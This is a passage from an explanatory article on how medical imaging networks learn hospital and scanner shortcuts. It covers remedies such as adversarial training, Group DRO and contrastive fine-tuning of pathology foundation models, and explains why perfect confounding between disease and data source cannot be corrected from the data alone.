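The AUC at the Stanford hospital fell from 0.791 to 0.747, while in Boston it rose from 0.703 to 0.739. The drop at Stanford would be expected if the network had stopped using a shortcut that worked there. The gain in Boston was modest but fairly consistent over three training runs. A simpler method gave the network the view as an extra input and set that input to its average value during testing. It reached 0.715 in Boston, but this gain over 0.703 is within the variation between runs.

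Adversarial training penalises even a perfect detector when prevalence differs between sources. If 40% of lesions at clinic A and 4% at clinic B are cancerous, a perfect detector would flag lesions at those rates, and the adversary could use its answers to help predict the clinic. Training the adversary separately on diseased and healthy cases avoids this, because a perfect detector gives the same answer for every case in each group.

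A related approach, disentanglement, splits the embedding into one part for the disease and one for the confounder, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. Müller and Berens compared several versions of this approach with adversarial training and rebalancing. They used the X-rays and also retinal scans, in which the disease was drusen (deposits under the retina) and the confounder was an artificial image filter. The table shows results on tests where the association between disease and confounder was reversed. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the confounder from the part of the network used for the disease. Guessing would give 50%.

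| Training method | AUC, fluid around lungs | Accuracy for sex | AUC, drusen | Accuracy for filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Disentanglement (distance correlation) and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |

Rebalancing removed most of the harm, even though the confounder was still readable. This is expected, because rebalancing stops the cue from being useful but doesn't hide it. On the X-rays, adding disentanglement to rebalancing gave almost no further benefit. The benchmark used very strong associations and compressed each image to four numbers, so the ranking of methods may not hold for ordinary hospital data. In a separate test on handwritten digits, none of the methods helped much until the association reached about 85%.

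All these methods require a known confounder. In *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues instead penalised a network whenever its map of influential pixels showed more activity outside the lungs than inside. They also discouraged it from relying too heavily on shape, texture or brightness alone. The network's F1 score on a pooled COVID-19 collection rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

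That is weak evidence against shortcuts, because the test images came from the same pooled collection. The paper also describes adding rotated and blurred copies of images before splitting the data, so copies of one X-ray could appear in both the training and test sets. A scanner can also leave traces in the lung area of an image.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a network can do badly on a small group at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), which applied it to heart scans, gives the quantity to minimise as

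max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n_g images in group g. For the skin clinics, the groups would be the four combinations of clinic and diagnosis. The tint rule is right for 68% of all photographs but for none of clinic B's cancers. Suppose another rule, based on the lesion, is right for 65% in every group. Average accuracy favours the tint, and worst-group accuracy favours the lesion.

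The main weakness is that the worst group is often tiny. A large network can memorise clinic B's 20 cancers, which brings their training loss close to zero even if the network hasn't learned to recognise cancer.

Group DRO also requires a group label for each image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes Just Train Twice, which avoids this by training a first network briefly, then giving more weight to the images it gets wrong when training a second. The shortcut often fails on these images, but they can also be mislabelled or difficult. Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the trained network and retrains only its last layer on a small balanced set, which again requires group labels.

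The gains from such methods are uncertain. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that independent benchmarks often give mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes matches or beats the specialised methods.

### Showing a foundation model the same tissue twice

Recent work on pathology foundation models has had more success by training on tissue that laboratories had stained and scanned in several ways. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* introduces a method of this kind called SPECTRA, which needs no disease labels. It uses a public dataset in which 46 types of human tissue were stained with 13 procedures and scanned on seven scanners, giving 91 combinations. The model receives a small piece of tissue in one combination and has to find the matching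 piece among 900 from another. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so recognising the stain or scanner doesn't help.

The team measured robustness with an index that looks at each image's nearest neighbours in the embedding. It counts neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital (SO) and neighbours with another class from the same hospital (OS):

index = SO / (SO + OS)

The index rose for all seven models, by between 0.05 and 0.37, and six ended between 0.88 and 0.91. Average performance also improved on separate tests of cancer classification and gene activity, but the predicted probabilities became less reliable for several models. The robustness figures may be slightly too favourable, because the team used the same index to decide when to stop training.

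Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report similar gains for ten models, raising the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's embeddings had grouped lymph-node images by hospital, but after fine-tuning they grouped them by whether they contained cancer, even though none of the five hospitals had supplied training data. The researchers work for a company, Waiv, and their preprint doesn't explain the training method, so other teams can't check or repeat it.

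### Why perfect confounding cannot be corrected

Under perfect confounding, where each diagnosis comes from its own source, no method can separate the effect of disease from the effect of source using the data alone. For example, if a measurement averages 14 at hospital A, where everyone is ill, and 10 at hospital B, where everyone is healthy, the data can't show how much of the difference comes from the disease and how much from the hospital.

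1. Write the measurement as Y = α + β · y + γ · a + ε. Here y is 1 for disease, a is 1 for hospital A, β is the effect of the disease and γ is the effect of the scanner.
2. Since every ill patient is at A and every healthy one at B, y equals a for every image. The formula becomes Y = α + (β + γ) · a + ε.
3. The data show that α is 10 and β + γ is 4. They fit a disease effect of 4 with no scanner effect, a scanner effect of 4 with no disease effect, or a disease effect of 10 with a scanner effect of −6.
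4. A correction method receives the same data in all three cases, so it gives the same answer. That answer can be right in only one of them.

The argument also holds for whole images and for any neural network. Any difference between the two sets of images could be a sign of disease or a trace of the scanner, and the images and labels are not enough to tell which. Adding a million more images from the same two hospitals would only make the estimate of the sum β + γ more precise.

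Each remedy fails because hospital A has no healthy patients and hospital B has no ill ones. Equal prevalence would require discarding one hospital. Reweighting can't give more weight to patients who aren't in the data, and worst-group training has no examples of them either. Harmonisation that equalises the averages removes the entire difference of 4, and an adversary that removes information about the hospital also removes information about the disease. The first COVID-19 collections came close to this situation.

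If a few images break the pattern, the team can correct for the bias, but only imprecisely. In a linear model, an association of strength V between source and disease multiplies the number of images needed for a given precision by 1 / (1 − V²). If source and disease are each evenly split and match in 95% of images, V is 0.9 and the team needs about five times as many images. If they match in 99%, it needs about 25 times as many.

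Removing the bias requires information from outside the dataset. Scans of healthy patients from hospital A would be enough to estimate the difference between the scanners, if that difference is the same for ill patients. Scans of the same people or tissue samples at both hospitals would also be enough, as in the dataset behind SPECTRA.

### Does more data solve the problem?

Merging more sources has advantages. In Liu and He's cross-dataset test, training on the merged collections gave the lowest average loss, although this is less impressive because the merged network had trained on pictures from every collection in the test. Results from pathology also give some support. Analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* reports that larger models trained on more varied data were among the best of the 20 that Kömen's team tested. Even so, no model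 scored above 0.877 on the robustness index, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*.

Each added source also brings its own recognizable patterns. When Liu and He merged all six of their photo collections, a network still identified which collection a picture came from 69.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Whether those traces matter depends on how much prevalence varies between the sources. For sources of equal size and an overall prevalence p,

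V² = variance of the prevalences / [p · (1 − p)]

This formula doesn't include the number of images or the number of sources. Ten clinics like A and ten like B give a V of 0.43, the same as one of each. Adding 18 clinics to the original two would reduce V to 0.14 if 22% of lesions at each new clinic were cancer, which is the average for A and B. So new sources weaken the association only if their prevalence is closer to the average than A's and B's.

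More sources can help even when V stays the same, because a network has to learn twenty different traces to exploit twenty clinics, while the signs of cancer are much the same at all of them. A new hospital is also more likely to resemble one that the network has seen. But adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 43% of Compton's comparisons.

A small amount of well-chosen data may improve robustness more than a large amount of ordinary data. SPECTRA used 50 slide images for training and raised Phikon-v2's robustness index from 0.47 to 0.84, close to the 0.86 of the best unaltered model in the study. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that adding a few slides with varied staining to the training data also made models more robust.
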